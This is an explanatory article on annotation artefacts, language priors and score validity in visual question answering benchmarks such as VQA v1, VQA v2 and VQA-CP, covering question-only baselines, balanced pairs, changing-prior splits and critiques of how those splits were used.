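# Annotation artefacts in visual question answering benchmarks: translated questions, semi-automatic labelling and the validity of scores

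## How a visual question answering benchmark turns pictures into a score

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. For example, a model might be shown a photograph of a kitchen, asked how the vegetables have been cut, and answer "diced". Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which consist of a fixed set of images, questions and reference answers, and a rule that turns a model's answers into a single score. Whether that score measures how well a model understands images, as readers tend to assume, depends on how people or programs made the questions and answers. This process leaves patterns in the data that a model can use instead of the image, and it can also make a model lose marks for correct answers.

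The first large English benchmark, VQA v1, appeared in 2015. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which later work usually cites under Antol's name, describes its construction in enough detail to follow one question from start to finish. A useful example is "How is [sic] the veggies being cut?", which Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018) use in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* to criticise the scoring rule.

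### From a photograph to ten answers

The photographs in VQA v1 come from COCO, a collection that Lin, Maire and colleagues built for research on object recognition and described in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). They chose 91 kinds of object that a four-year-old would recognise and looked for photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. A search for "dog" tends to return one large dog in the middle of the frame, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned cluttered everyday scenes. VQA v1 uses 204,721 of the resulting images. The choice of images affected the answers that people later gave, among which "frisbee" occurs 7,671 times and "giraffe" 4,027 times, but "car" only 1,331 times. A model that learns these frequencies learns what is common in COCO, but rather little about what is common in everyday life.

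Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the questions. Agrawal and colleagues wanted questions that were easy for people and hard for machines. In pilot studies, they asked workers for questions that would trouble a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot", and the robot version produced the most interesting and diverse questions. In the final instructions, they described a robot that could already recognise objects, scenes, facial expressions and colours, and asked workers to stump it with a question that required the image and that any human could easily answer from it. Three workers each wrote one question per image, and the later ones saw the earlier questions so that they would ask something else. All three could see the picture as they wrote, which turned out to be important.

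Ten other workers then answered each question while looking at the image. The instructions asked for "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence", and 89.32% of the answers are a single word, short enough for a program to mark. Workers still gave different answers to the same question. For the vegetables, four wrote "diced", two "cubed", two "squares", one "with knife", and one something else. Jolly and colleagues found that all ten people gave the same answer to only 35% of the questions in the validation part of VQA v1.

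### From a model's answer to a place on the leaderboard

The benchmark's builders divide the images and their questions into training, validation and test sets. Developers train a model on the training set, check it on the validation set, and upload its answers for the test set to a server that returns a score. Agrawal and colleagues split the test set into four parts. Test-dev is for debugging, test-standard supplies the figures for papers and the public leaderboard, and test-challenge decides the annual competition. Nobody publishes results on test-reserve, which serves as a check, because a model that scores much higher on test-standard than on test-reserve has probably been tuned to the leaderboard. The rules of the 2016 VQA challenge also limit each user to one upload a day and five in total, with a looser limit for test-dev.

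These precautions protect against a model fitting itself to particular test questions, but not against a pattern that runs through the whole dataset, because workers following the same instructions wrote both the training and test questions.

In 2015, the paper's best model answered each question by choosing from the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data. One network, already trained to recognise objects, converts the image into a list of numbers. A second network reads the question word by word and produces another list. The model brings both lists to the same length, multiplies them entry by entry, uses the product to compute a probability for each of the 1,000 answers, and outputs the most probable one. Answers chosen from a fixed list are called classification answers, as opposed to free-form answers, which a model composes word by word. The 1,000 answers cover 82.67% of those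 that people gave. The model cannot produce the rest, however well it processes the picture. VQA v1 also has a multiple-choice version with 18 options per question. These include the correct answer, guesses from people who had not seen the image, the ten most popular answers in the dataset, and random answers to fill the remaining places.

Before scoring, a program tidies the text. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it makes everything lower case, removes articles, turns number words into digits and replaces most punctuation with spaces. Then it looks for an exact match, meaning that an answer counts only if it equals a reference answer string, and applies this formula:

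accuracy = min(number of people who gave the answer / 3, 1)

A model that answers "cubed" matches two of the ten people's answers and scores min(2/3, 1) = 0.67. "Diced" matches four and scores 1. Tidying removes the article from "with a knife", so it matches the one answer of "with knife" and scores 0.33. An answer that none of the ten people wrote scores 0, even if it is correct.

The official scoring tool gives slightly different numbers. It leaves out each of the ten people in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine answers, and averages the ten results. This makes machine scores comparable with human ones, because a person's answer can only be checked against the other nine. For "cubed", eight of the ten sets include both people who gave that answer and yield 2/3, while the other two include only one of them and yield 1/3, so the average is 0.60.

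| People who gave the answer | Plain formula | Official tool | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | with knife |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | cubed, squares |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | |
| 4 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 | diced |

The leaderboard shows the mean score over all questions. The best model in the 2015 paper reached 58.16% on test-standard, and the top entry in late October 2016 had 60.60%. People scored 83.30%.

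### What a score can pick up besides seeing

A high place on the leaderboard is supposed to show that a model understands images. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim made from it. If a model could earn nearly the same score with the images removed, the score has low validity as a measure of image understanding. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes four parts of a benchmark that must connect for a score to be valid: a phenomenon, a task that represents it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In VQA v1, the phenomenon is understanding images, the task is answering Turk workers' questions about COCO photographs, the metric is VQA accuracy, and the claim is that one model understands images better than another. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles presented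 some evidence of validity.

An annotation artefact is a regularity in a dataset that comes from how the dataset was made, not from the task it is meant to test. The term comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which studied a text-only task. Crowd workers had read a sentence and written three new ones: one that must be true given the first, one that might be, and one that cannot be. To write the impossible one quickly, many workers used a negation such as "nobody" or "never". A simple word-counting classifier given only the new sentences could therefore classify 67% of them correctly in one large dataset, where always choosing the most common class gives 34.3%. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artefacts do not make any single example wrong. The problem is in the distribution of examples, so checking them one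 by one for errors will miss it. VQA v1 has a similar problem. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) points out that workers, who could see the picture, asked "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only when there was one.

A shortcut is a way to get right answers without using the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, such as answering "yes" to every question that opens with "Is there a". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that such rules do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.

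Many shortcuts in VQA rely on a language prior, the tendency of a question's wording to predict its answer whatever the image shows. For example, the answer to "What color is the banana?" is usually "yellow". Some priors reflect the world, while others, as with the clock towers, reflect the dataset, and training gives a model no reason to distinguish them. The difference matters when repairing a benchmark, because new instructions can change what workers ask but not facts about the world, such as the usual color of bananas.

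One way to find out how well a model can do from the wording alone is to train and test it on the questions without the images. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) treats the accuracy of such a question-only model as an intuitive measure of how strong the language priors are. On VQA v1's test-dev set, the question-only model scored 50.39% and the matching model with images scored 57.75%.

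A blind test withholds the image from a model that normally sees it. In *HumanVQA* (2026), twelve models that accept plain text received only the question and the answer options, and eight that cannot run without a picture received a uniform grey one. Accuracy was 49–60% without the real images and 57–94% with them. A fair comparison should change nothing else, so *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, keeps the same prompt and scoring rules. The "Blind LLM" baseline in *SAW-Bench* (2026) instead replaces the sighted model with a language-only one. A question-only model shows how well answers can be predicted from patterns in the benchmark's own training questions, while a modern blind test also reflects the model's prior knowledge and any hints in the answer options.

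### Scores that come out too high or too low

Artefacts of this kind cause inflation, where a model gives right answers without having the ability being tested. A model that is marked right for answering "yellow" to a grey rectangle is an example. The opposite error is deflation, where a model has the ability but is marked wrong. Deflation is well known in educational testing. The National Academies describe students' scores that are "invalidly low" because of anxiety and that become more accurate once the student is familiar with the test format.

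Wording is the usual cause of deflated scores in VQA. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had five people judge each of about 22,100 model answers. In 16.33% of cases, at least four of the five accepted an answer that VQA accuracy scored below 0.5. One model, asked which country's flag a picture showed, answered "american" and got 0 because the references were "usa" and "united states of america". In 1.72% of cases, an answer that the judges rejected got a high score. The judges were checking whether each answer was correct, so they would have accepted lucky guesses, and the low figure is therefore not evidence that inflated scores are rare.

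Both errors can affect the same score without being visible in the total. A model that gained eight points from guessing and lost eight to wording would score the same as an equally able model that did neither. Each choice made in building the benchmark therefore has to be checked for both errors.

One such choice is who writes the questions. People looking at the picture produced the clock-tower pattern, but using a machine instead does not remove the problem. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% of the benchmarks in their review use language models to generate items, and *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found artefacts in machine-written sentences, much as in human-written ones. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tests this choice by having a language model write four variants of a question from a common template.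 Only the material the model receives differs, starting with the image alone. Poor questions can also lower scores. Mañas and colleagues examined 400 answers that people had accepted but the metric had marked wrong, and attributed 18% of them to overly broad or bad questions or to generic answers. One example was a question about "the current condition of these animals" for a picture of a baby elephant.

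Translation has been part of the field from the start. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues mention a dataset from the same period for which people translated Chinese questions about COCO images into English. Suppose software translates the vegetable question and its answers into another language. If it uses one word for both "diced" and "cubed", the combined answer has six votes, and a model that would have scored 0.67 gets full marks. If it mistranslates "diced" as a word for gambling dice, a model's correct answer in that language may match none of the reference answers. If translation makes the wording plainer and more repetitive, certain question forms could also become more strongly associated with certain answers.

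A short list of possible answers can also raise scores by making guessing easier, or lower them by leaving out some correct answers. The 2015 model that scored 58.16% on open-ended questions scored 63.09% with 18 options. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since a model choosing from a list doesn't have to produce the exact wording the benchmark accepts.

Exact match penalises synonyms, and it penalises people as well as models. In VQA v1, people scored 95.77% on yes/no questions but 72.67% on those whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% use exact matching at least in part. VQA's threshold of three people also allows a minority answer to get full marks. Jolly and colleagues show a question on which "yes" earns 100% although most people said "no". When people split six to four between yes and no, a model gets full marks for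 either answer. If ten people write ten different answers, the most that any model can score on the question is 0.30.

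## Answers that can be guessed from the question: the evidence from English benchmarks

In VQA v1, models could often guess the answer from the opening words of the question. Goyal and colleagues found that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that start with "How many". A program that answers "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a", without using the rest of the question or the image, gets a VQA accuracy of 87% on those questions. Most measurements of how much models relied on such patterns date from 2015 and 2016 and used models far weaker than today's. The model scores are therefore out of date, but the patterns are in the data, and any model trained on it can learn them.

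### Why the wording gives the answer away

Some of these patterns come from the world, as with the yellow bananas, and others from the images in the dataset. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (*Yin and Yang*, 2015) studied yes/no questions about clip-art scenes that workers assembled from a fixed library of figures and objects. The library has no rain and no open doors, so the answer to "Is it raining?" is always "no".

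The clock-tower pattern has a different cause, which *Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2016) calls visual priming bias. The question writers could see the picture and asked about what caught their eye, so the fact that they asked a question is evidence about the picture. The answer to questions starting with "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time. Priming can also favour "no". In the clip-art data, 22 test questions start with "Are there leaves on", and answering "no" to all of them scores 98.18%. Many of the scenes contain trees in full leaf, but people only thought to ask about leaves when the branches were bare. Priming affects open questions too. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) points out that workers asked "What covers the ground?" only when the ground was covered with snow.

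Telling workers to write questions that require the image did not prevent the problem. The clock-tower question follows that instruction, since nobody can know the answer without seeing the picture, but the pattern that makes the answer easy to guess appears only across many questions.

Das and colleagues hid the picture from the person asking the questions. To build their dataset, VisDial, they paired workers in a live chat. One worker saw only a one-line caption and asked questions in order to imagine the scene, and the other saw the image and answered. VisDial and VQA v1 both use COCO photographs, but Das and colleagues report that 46.96% of yes/no answers are "yes" in VisDial, compared with 61.40% in VQA v1. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the VisDial workers also had a different goal from the VQA v1 workers, who were trying to stump a robot. Still, the lower share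 in VisDial is what one would expect if priming produced the surplus of "yes" in VQA v1.

Answers in VisDial could often be guessed from the question, even though the people asking could not see the picture. Das and colleagues had models rank 100 candidate answers to each question. A model given only the question ranked the human answer first 41.24% of the time, compared with 43.33% for the same kind of model given the image as well. People who cannot see a picture also ask questions that can't be answered from it, and VisDial contains many answers such as "I can't tell".

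### The best score without the image

How much could a model gain from wording alone, if it used the wording as well as possible? Write P(q) for the share of a benchmark's questions that have the wording q, and P(a|q) for the share of those questions whose correct answer is a. A question-only model has to give the same answer every time it receives the same wording, because it has nothing else to go on. Call that answer f(q). The model is right on a fraction P(f(q)|q) of the questions with that wording, so its accuracy over the whole benchmark is

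accuracy = Σ P(q) × P(f(q)|q), summed over all wordings q

The choice of answer for one wording has no effect on the other terms. The model therefore does best by giving the most common answer to each wording:

best question-only accuracy = Σ P(q) × max P(a|q), where the maximum is over answers a

VQA's scoring rule gives partial credit, so the same argument applies with P(a|q) replaced by the average score that answer a earns on questions worded q.

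This formula does not include P(a), the overall frequency of each answer, so equalising overall frequencies is not enough. Goyal and colleagues report that the answer is "yes" for 98% of the "Is there a clock" questions and "no" for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing". Suppose a benchmark consisted of 28% clock questions and 72% standing questions. "Yes" would then be correct for 0.28 × 0.98 + 0.72 × 0.31 = 50% of all questions, so a program that always gave the same answer would score 50%. A program that chose its answer from the first few words of the question would score 0.28 × 0.98 + 0.72 × 0.69 = 77%. To lower that score, the benchmark's builders have to make the answers to each question more evenly distributed. If every wording had two equally common answers, the formula would give 50% however often each answer occurred overall.

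The formula is difficult to apply to a real dataset because many questions occur only once. A wording that occurs once has a single correct answer, so its maximum is 1. Summing over exact wordings would therefore give a figure close to 100%, which no actual model could reach because most of those wordings would not be in its training data. A usable version has to group similar questions, find the common answers in one set and score them on another.

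Zhang and colleagues tested how well the clip-art questions could be answered from their wording alone. Their program stored the most common training answer for each four-word opening and looked it up at test time, answering "yes" if the opening was new. Always answering "yes" scored 68.67%, the lookup 75.11%, and a neural network that read the whole question 78.90%. Agrawal and colleagues ran similar tests on the questions about photographs in VQA v1, where always answering "yes" scored 29.66%, giving the most popular answer for each question type scored 37.54%, and their best question-only network scored 50.39%. Each method uses more of the wording than the one before, but even the last score is a lower bound on the accuracy possible from the wording alone, since a better network might find patterns that this one missed.

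### Early tests without the image

Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015), in *Ask Your Neurons*, tested a question-only model on DAQUAR, an early set of 12,468 questions and answers about photographs of indoor scenes. It scored 17.15%, compared with 19.43% for their best model with images and 50.20% for people who could see the photographs. On a reduced version, with 297 test questions about 25 images, the best scores were 32.32% without images and 34.68% with them. One version of the model scored higher without images (32.32% against 29.27%), but the difference is only about nine questions and may be chance.

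Malinowski and colleagues also asked people to answer without the photographs. They give the share of correct answers as 7.86% in the text but 7.34% in the results table. The lower figure is probably right, because the table lists 7.86% as the score of an older system. With either figure, the question-only model scored more than twice as high as people who couldn't see the photographs. The gap remained on a more lenient measure that accepts closely related words, where the model scored 22.80% and people 13.17%, so people's use of the wrong synonym does not seem to explain all of it.

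Malinowski and colleagues thought their model had learnt patterns that can be regarded as a form of common sense. This fits some of the examples, such as the model's guess that the object on a stove is a tea kettle, but not others as well. The question-only model answered "6" to "How many burner knobs are there?" because the training set contained exactly this question with only that answer. People have plenty of common sense about kitchens, so the model presumably did better than them because it had learnt patterns specific to DAQUAR.

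VQA v1 allows the same comparison on a much larger scale. Agrawal and colleagues had three people answer each question without the image. The table compares their scores with those of the best question-only network and the matching network with images. The human and machine scores come from different parts of the test set, so small differences between them mean little.

| Type of answer | People, no image | Model, no image | Model with image | People with image |
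|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40.81% | 50.39% | 57.75% | 83.30% |
| Yes/no | 67.60% | 78.41% | 80.50% | 95.77% |
| Number | 25.77% | 34.68% | 36.77% | 83.39% |
| Other | 21.22% | 30.03% | 43.08% | 72.67% |

Agrawal and colleagues took the low human scores in the first column as evidence that visual information is critical to the task. People do need the image, and so would a model that scored 83%, but a model that scores in the fifties may not be using it much. Adding the image raised the model's score by about two points on yes/no and number questions and by 13 points on the remaining questions, which accounted for nearly all of the overall gain.

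Agrawal and colleagues give results by question type for a simpler network that ignores word order, and these separate knowledge of the world from knowledge of the dataset more clearly. On questions starting with "Is there", the model scored 86.50% without the image and 86.37% with it, while people without the image scored 72.48%. On "What sport" questions, adding the image raised the model's score from 37.96% to 81.12%, so it could use a photograph well when the answer depended on the scene as a whole. On "How many" questions, it scored 43.78% without the image and 40.33% with it.

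A small gap between the blind and sighted scores, as in the counting result, can mean that the question gives away the answer, that the model is bad at using images, or both. Counting requires looking at the image, and people reached 86.32% on the counting questions, but the networks of 2015 received only one summary of the entire photograph, which was little help in counting objects. Human scores help to tell these explanations apart, and so does testing stronger models, which is one reason why blind results for current models need separate treatment.

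Visual7W, another popular benchmark, had the same problem as DAQUAR and VQA v1. In the 2019 journal version of their paper, Goyal and colleagues cite Visual7W results in which a question-only baseline scored 46.2% and the corresponding model with images scored 52.1%.

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh tested three sighted models on VQA v1's validation questions. The models were the network from the original VQA paper, a newer one that gives more weight to relevant parts of the image, and the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge. When given the image and only the first half of each question, the models gave the same answer as they did to the whole question in 40%, 49% and 45% of cases respectively. The researchers also compared each model's answers across images for the 263 questions that occur with at least 25 different images. The oldest model gave the same answer for at least half of the images on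 56% of these questions, and the two newer ones did so on 42% and 40%.

Models scored above their own average on questions where they gave the same answer for just over half of the images. The challenge winner's accuracy was 73% on these questions, compared with 60.36% overall. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh remark that such behaviour is in a sense "correct", because training rewards a model for capturing the statistics of the dataset. They ask whether the remedy should be new kinds of model or datasets with different biases.

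### Two images for every question

Zhang and colleagues had already tried changing the data. They showed workers a clip-art scene with a yes/no question and asked them to alter the scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. The result is a balanced pair, two similar images with different answers to the same question.

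On the original clip-art questions, the question-only network scored 78.90%, a network that also received a description of the whole scene scored 78.49%, and one that focused on the objects named in the question scored 79.20%. Adding the image therefore raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points. After Zhang and colleagues balanced both the training and test sets, the same three networks scored 63.33%, 71.03% and 74.65%. The question-only score stayed above 50% because VQA accuracy gives credit for minority answers and some scenes had no successful counterpart. Always answering "no" scored 63.85%, so the question alone no longer helped.

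Workers couldn't edit photographs in this way, so for VQA v2 Goyal and colleagues had them choose a second photograph instead. VGGNet, an object-recognition network, turned every COCO photograph into a list of numbers, and a program found the 24 photographs whose lists were closest to that of the original. A worker saw these 24 with the question and its existing answer, and picked one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. Whatever the question assumed had to be true of the new photograph. For example, "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if a woman is visible. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen photograph, and their most common answer became the new reference answer.

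Workers could also select "not possible", and did so for 22% of the questions, about 135,000 in all. Sometimes the object in question was so small in the original image that none of the similar photographs contained it. Sometimes the required answer was too rare, as when the worker had to find a banana that was not yellow. Goyal and colleagues thought that showing more than 24 candidates would reduce these failures but cost more, and would never eliminate them, since COCO may well contain no image of a woman flying. The unpaired questions stayed in the dataset with their single image, so the method was least able to correct the bias in questions whose answers rarely vary in the real world.

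For about another 9% of questions, the ten new workers' most common answer matched the old one, because people disagreed or the first worker had made a mistake. That leaves roughly 70 in every 100 original questions with two different answers. These numbers give a rough ceiling on the accuracy of a model that sees only the question. A hundred original questions become 178 question-image combinations, of which 78 are new. The model can get at most one answer right in each of the 70 pairs with different answers, both in the 8 or so pairs with the same answer, and all 22 unpaired questions. That makes 108 out of 178, or about 61%, ignoring partial credit. No real model would come near this, as it would have to know the answer to every unpaired question in advance, but the ceiling shows that imperfect pairing leaves considerable room for guessing.

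The answers became more varied. "Baseball" overtook "tennis" as the most common answer to "What sport" questions, and frisbee, skiing and surfing became more common. Goyal and colleagues measured the change using entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more options. Averaged over question types, entropy rose by 56%. The accuracy of the best guess depends only on how common the most common answer is, whereas entropy also rises when the rare answers become more varied, so a 56% rise in entropy does not mean that guessing became 56% harder.

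### What balancing did to the scores

Goyal and colleagues then trained several models on VQA v1 and on VQA v2, and tested them on the validation questions of each. The "always yes" column shows the score for answering "yes" to every question. The language-only model is the network from the original VQA paper without its image input. HieCoAtt and MCB are more advanced models that weight different parts of the image, and MCB won the 2016 challenge. "Half of v2" is a subset of the v2 training set, about the same size as the v1 training set.

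| Trained on | Tested on | Always "yes" | Language-only | Original VQA network | HieCoAtt | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | v1 | 27.38% | 48.21% | 54.40% | 57.09% | 60.36% |
| v1 | v2 | 24.04% | 41.40% | 47.56% | 50.31% | 54.22% |
| Half of v2 | v2 | 24.04% | 41.47% | 49.23% | 51.88% | 56.08% |
| All of v2 | v2 | 24.04% | 43.01% | 51.62% | 54.57% | 59.14% |

Models trained on the old set scored between 6.1 and 6.8 points lower on the new test questions than on the old ones, and Goyal and colleagues concluded that the models had been exploiting language priors. This conclusion is hard to avoid for the language-only model, which fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. It never receives an image, so the drop must come from the questions and their reference answers. However, people may agree less on the answer when a question was written for a different picture, which would lower every model's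 score a little.

The drop for the models with images is harder to interpret, because the new photographs are also more difficult. Workers chose each one from the 24 most similar to the original, so a model has to detect a small difference to answer both correctly. Goyal and colleagues describe this as an additional challenge. The selection may also have disadvantaged some models more than others. The original VQA network and HieCoAtt both take their image features from VGGNet, which was also used to find the 24 similar photographs, so the paired photographs are likely to have similar features in both models. MCB uses a different, stronger image network and lost the least, 6.14 points against 6.84 and 6.78. With only three models, this is suggestive at most.

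Comparing the second and third rows is a better test of how the old training data affected the models. The test questions are the same and the amount of training data is about the same, so neither the harder photographs nor the larger dataset can explain a difference. Training on balanced data raised the three models with images by 1.67, 1.57 and 1.86 points, and the language-only model by 0.07. Evidently, the old data had led the models with images to rely on the image less than they could. These gains are much smaller than the headline drop of six or seven points. Training on all of the new training set instead of half added another two to three points for the models with images, which Goyal and colleagues took as a sign that these models needed more data.

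The table also shows how much the image improved accuracy before and after balancing. The original VQA network gives the fairest comparison, since the language-only model has nearly the same design. Its advantage over that model was 54.40 − 48.21 = 6.19 points on the old benchmark and 51.62 − 43.01 = 8.61 on the new one. For MCB, the advantage grew from 12.15 points to 16.13. Without retraining, the advantages hardly changed. On the new questions, the original network trained on v1 was 6.16 points ahead of the language-only model, and MCB was 12.82 ahead. The new test questions therefore lowered scores by about the same amount with or without images, and the image's contribution grew only when the training data changed too.

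Guessing still accounted for much of the score after balancing. The language-only model earned 73% as many points as MCB, down from 80% before. MCB's 59% on the new validation questions was therefore still a badly misleading measure of how many it answered using the image.

Accuracy changed the most on yes/no questions. MCB's accuracy on them fell from 81.20% to 70.40% when it was tested on the new questions without retraining, and recovered to 77.37% when it was retrained on the full new training set. On questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers, its accuracy fell only from 51.19% to 47.90% and then recovered completely. This is the pattern we would expect from priming, which is clearest in questions about whether something is there.

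Balancing also made it easier to tell models apart. In the 2016 challenge, the top four entries were within 0.15 points of each other on yes/no questions, but 7.03 points apart on questions that were neither yes/no nor numerical. Goyal and colleagues suspected that a shared language prior was hiding real differences, and their results support this. MCB beat HieCoAtt by 1.21 points on the old yes/no questions and by 5.57 on the new ones, after retraining. An artefact that raises every score by a similar amount can therefore matter even to people who only care about the ranking, because here it hid most of the gap between two rather different models.

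Pairs allow stricter scoring, in which a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images. A question-only model gives the same answer twice, so it scores zero on any pair with different answers. In the clip-art experiment, the network that used the image and focused on the relevant objects got 9.84% of pairs right after training on the old data and 34.73% after training on balanced data. On photographs, HieCoAtt got 13.5% of pairs right before retraining on balanced data and 17.7% afterwards. It gave identical answers to both images in 59.9% of pairs before retraining and still did so in 49.4% afterwards.

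The language prior also remained in the official test. After training on VQA v2's training and validation sets, the language-only model scored 44.26% overall on test-standard and 67.01% on yes/no questions, where always answering "yes" scored 61.20%. Guessing still helped because the training and test sets shared the remaining imbalance in answers. VQA-CP was designed to remove this advantage by making different answers common in training and in testing.

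## Tests that change which answers are common

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built VQA-CP, where "CP" stands for "changing priors". They redistributed existing questions and pictures between training and test, making one version from VQA v1 and one from VQA v2.

### How VQA-CP separates the answers

Agrawal and colleagues merged the training and validation questions, because the reference answers to the official test questions are not public. They then grouped questions that share the same first few words (the question type) and the same reference answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group only if they have the same answer, such as "white". They put each whole group into either the training set or the test set.

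In an invented example, 90 questions start with "What color is the". The answer is "white" for 45 of them, "black" for 30 and "green" for 15. The table compares an ordinary random split with one made by the VQA-CP method.

| | White | Black | Green | Score for always answering "white" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, training | 30 | 20 | 10 | |
| Random split, test | 15 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| VQA-CP split, training | 45 | 0 | 15 | |
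| VQA-CP split, test | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0% |

A model can hardly answer "black" if the word never appears in its training data, so the program that assigns the groups also tries to cover the test set's vocabulary in training. After putting the "black" group into the test set, it looks for other groups that contain the same words, such as "What color are the" questions with the answer "black", and puts one of them into the training set. It stops when the test set holds about a third of the data and puts the remaining groups into the training set. In VQA-CP v2, the training questions contain 99.01% of the content words in the test questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers. Unfamiliar words can therefore explain only a small part of any fall in accuracy.

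In VQA-CP v1, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. For "Is there a" questions, it changes from "no" to "yes".

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested six methods on both the original and the rearranged datasets. One method gives the most common training answer for each question type. Three others, the question-only network, the original VQA network and MCB, appeared in the previous section. The remaining two are NMN, which builds a network from small modules to suit the structure of each question, and SAN, which uses the question to pick out relevant parts of the image in several steps.

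| Model | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per type | 35.13% | 8.39% | 32.06% | 8.76% |
| Question-only network | 48.23% | 20.16% | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| Original VQA network | 54.40% | 23.51% | 51.61% | 19.73% |
| NMN | 54.83% | 29.64% | 51.62% | 27.47% |
| SAN | 55.86% | 26.88% | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| MCB | 60.97% | 34.39% | 59.71% | 36.33% |

The four models that used images lost between 23 and 32 points. The training sets of VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2 both have about 440,000 questions, so the drop is not due to the amount of training data. SAN scored higher than NMN on the original datasets but lower on the rearranged ones.

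Accuracy fell most on questions with few plausible answers. MCB's accuracy fell from 77.91% to 41.01% on yes/no questions, but only from 51.76% to 40.57% on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers. On the yes/no questions of VQA-CP v2, all four models that were given images scored between 34% and 41%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so what the models had learnt in training made them worse than chance.

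### What a low score shows

A model that can use the image may still score below chance on a shifted test. Suppose a model reads the image correctly 70% of the time, and the answer to 80% of the training questions of some type is "no". Out of 100 such questions, the model will correctly read "yes" from the image for 14 of the 20 "yes" questions, and wrongly read "yes" for 24 of the 80 "no" questions. So even when the model reads "yes", "no" is more likely to be correct. A model trained to maximise accuracy will therefore always answer "no" and score 80%, while one that relied on the image would score 70%. On a shifted test in which every answer is "yes", the first model scores 0% and the second still scores 70%, although both read images equally well.

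A low score on a shifted split thus shows that a model's answers depended on the training frequencies staying the same, but not how much the model can get from an image. The example also casts doubt on the original benchmark, which gives the higher score to the model that never uses the image.

Agrawal and colleagues' GVQA model, a modification of SAN, illustrates this trade-off. It removes the question type from the text before using the text to search the image, and it handles yes/no questions by checking whether the thing mentioned is in the image. GVQA scored 12.35 points higher than SAN on VQA-CP v1 but 4.74 points lower on the ordinary VQA v1. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 35.34% to 64.72%. On questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, accuracy rose by only 0.16 points.

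### High scores without better use of the image

Researchers soon developed many methods to reduce models' reliance on language priors and tested them on VQA-CP. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) raises three objections to how they used the benchmark.

In VQA-CP, the answers that are common in training for a given question type are rare in the test, and vice versa. Researchers who know this can design a method that gains by favouring whatever was rare in training. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, and most researchers chose their settings by looking at the test scores, which can lead them to exploit the same inversion unintentionally. To check that a method still worked on ordinary data, researchers usually retrained the model on VQA v2, where the more balanced answers hide the harm that the method does when training answers are lopsided.

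To show how much these practices matter, Teney and colleagues tested some methods that are useless by design. The simplest counts how often each answer occurs in training for each of 65 question types, then draws answers at random, with rarer ones more likely, without using the image. Another gives the second-ranked answer from UpDown, a standard model that represents an image as a set of detected objects. The last pairs questions with randomly chosen images during training and penalises the model for giving the correct answer a high score. The first column of results below comes from 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training set, where the answer frequencies are unchanged from training.

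| Method | Held-out training questions | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 64.73% | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% |
| Inverted random guesses | 24.35% | 31.81% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% |
| UpDown, second choice | 30.90% | 40.61% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% |
| UpDown, random-image penalty | 54.24% | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% |

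Random guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions, where the best earlier scores were 72.78% and 31.12%. The random-image penalty had the highest overall score of any method listed, but it improved accuracy on the "other" questions by only a quarter of a point and lowered accuracy on the held-out questions by 10.5 points. Retraining on VQA v2, as was customary, made that drop appear to be only 2.7 points.

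A weaker version of the penalty raised accuracy on "other" questions from 43.95% to 45.99%, which Teney and colleagues consider a possible real improvement. They recommend testing the same trained model on both held-out and shifted questions, and focusing on the "other" questions because they are hard to guess correctly.

Their criticism applies beyond their own deliberately bad methods. In *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020) raised the best overall score on VQA-CP v2 from 49.50% to 57.59%, also by penalising a model for favouring the correct answer when it received a random picture. They describe this as forcing the model to understand images better. It may do that, but reversing the training prior could also raise the overall score.

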